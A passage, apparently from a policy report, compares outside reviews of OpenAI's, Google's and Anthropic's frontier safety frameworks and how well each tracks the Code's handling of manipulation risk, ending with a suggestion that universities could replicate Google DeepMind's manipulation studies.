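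| Oxford mapping, 2025 | Sets excerpts from companies' documents beside each safety measure in the Code's third draft | OpenAI's of May 2026, Google's version 3.1 of April 2026 and Anthropic's compliance framework |
| Future of Life Institute's indicators, 2025 | Describe which risks each company's framework covers and how it sets thresholds | OpenAI's and Google's |
| METR's comparison, December 2025 | Looks for common elements in twelve developers' safety policies | OpenAI's and Google's |
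| Future of Life Institute's index, summer 2026 | A panel of experts grades companies on a list of indicators | None of these three |

The Oxford mapping comes closest to a comparison with the Code, but it is also the most out of date. When it was written, the Code was in its third draft, which defined manipulation differently from the final text, and Google hadn't yet added its manipulation threshold. The mapping was a search for precedents in industry practice and was not intended to judge legal compliance.

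The Future of Life Institute's indicators are more useful on manipulation because they record which companies' frameworks cover it. The 2026 index is recent enough to take account of OpenAI's new framework, but its advice to make the thresholds measurable wasn't specific to manipulation, which has no separate grade.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence more directly than these reviews do. A university with enough money to pay participants could use Google DeepMind's published materials to repeat the company's manipulation studies on Gemini or a competitor's model.
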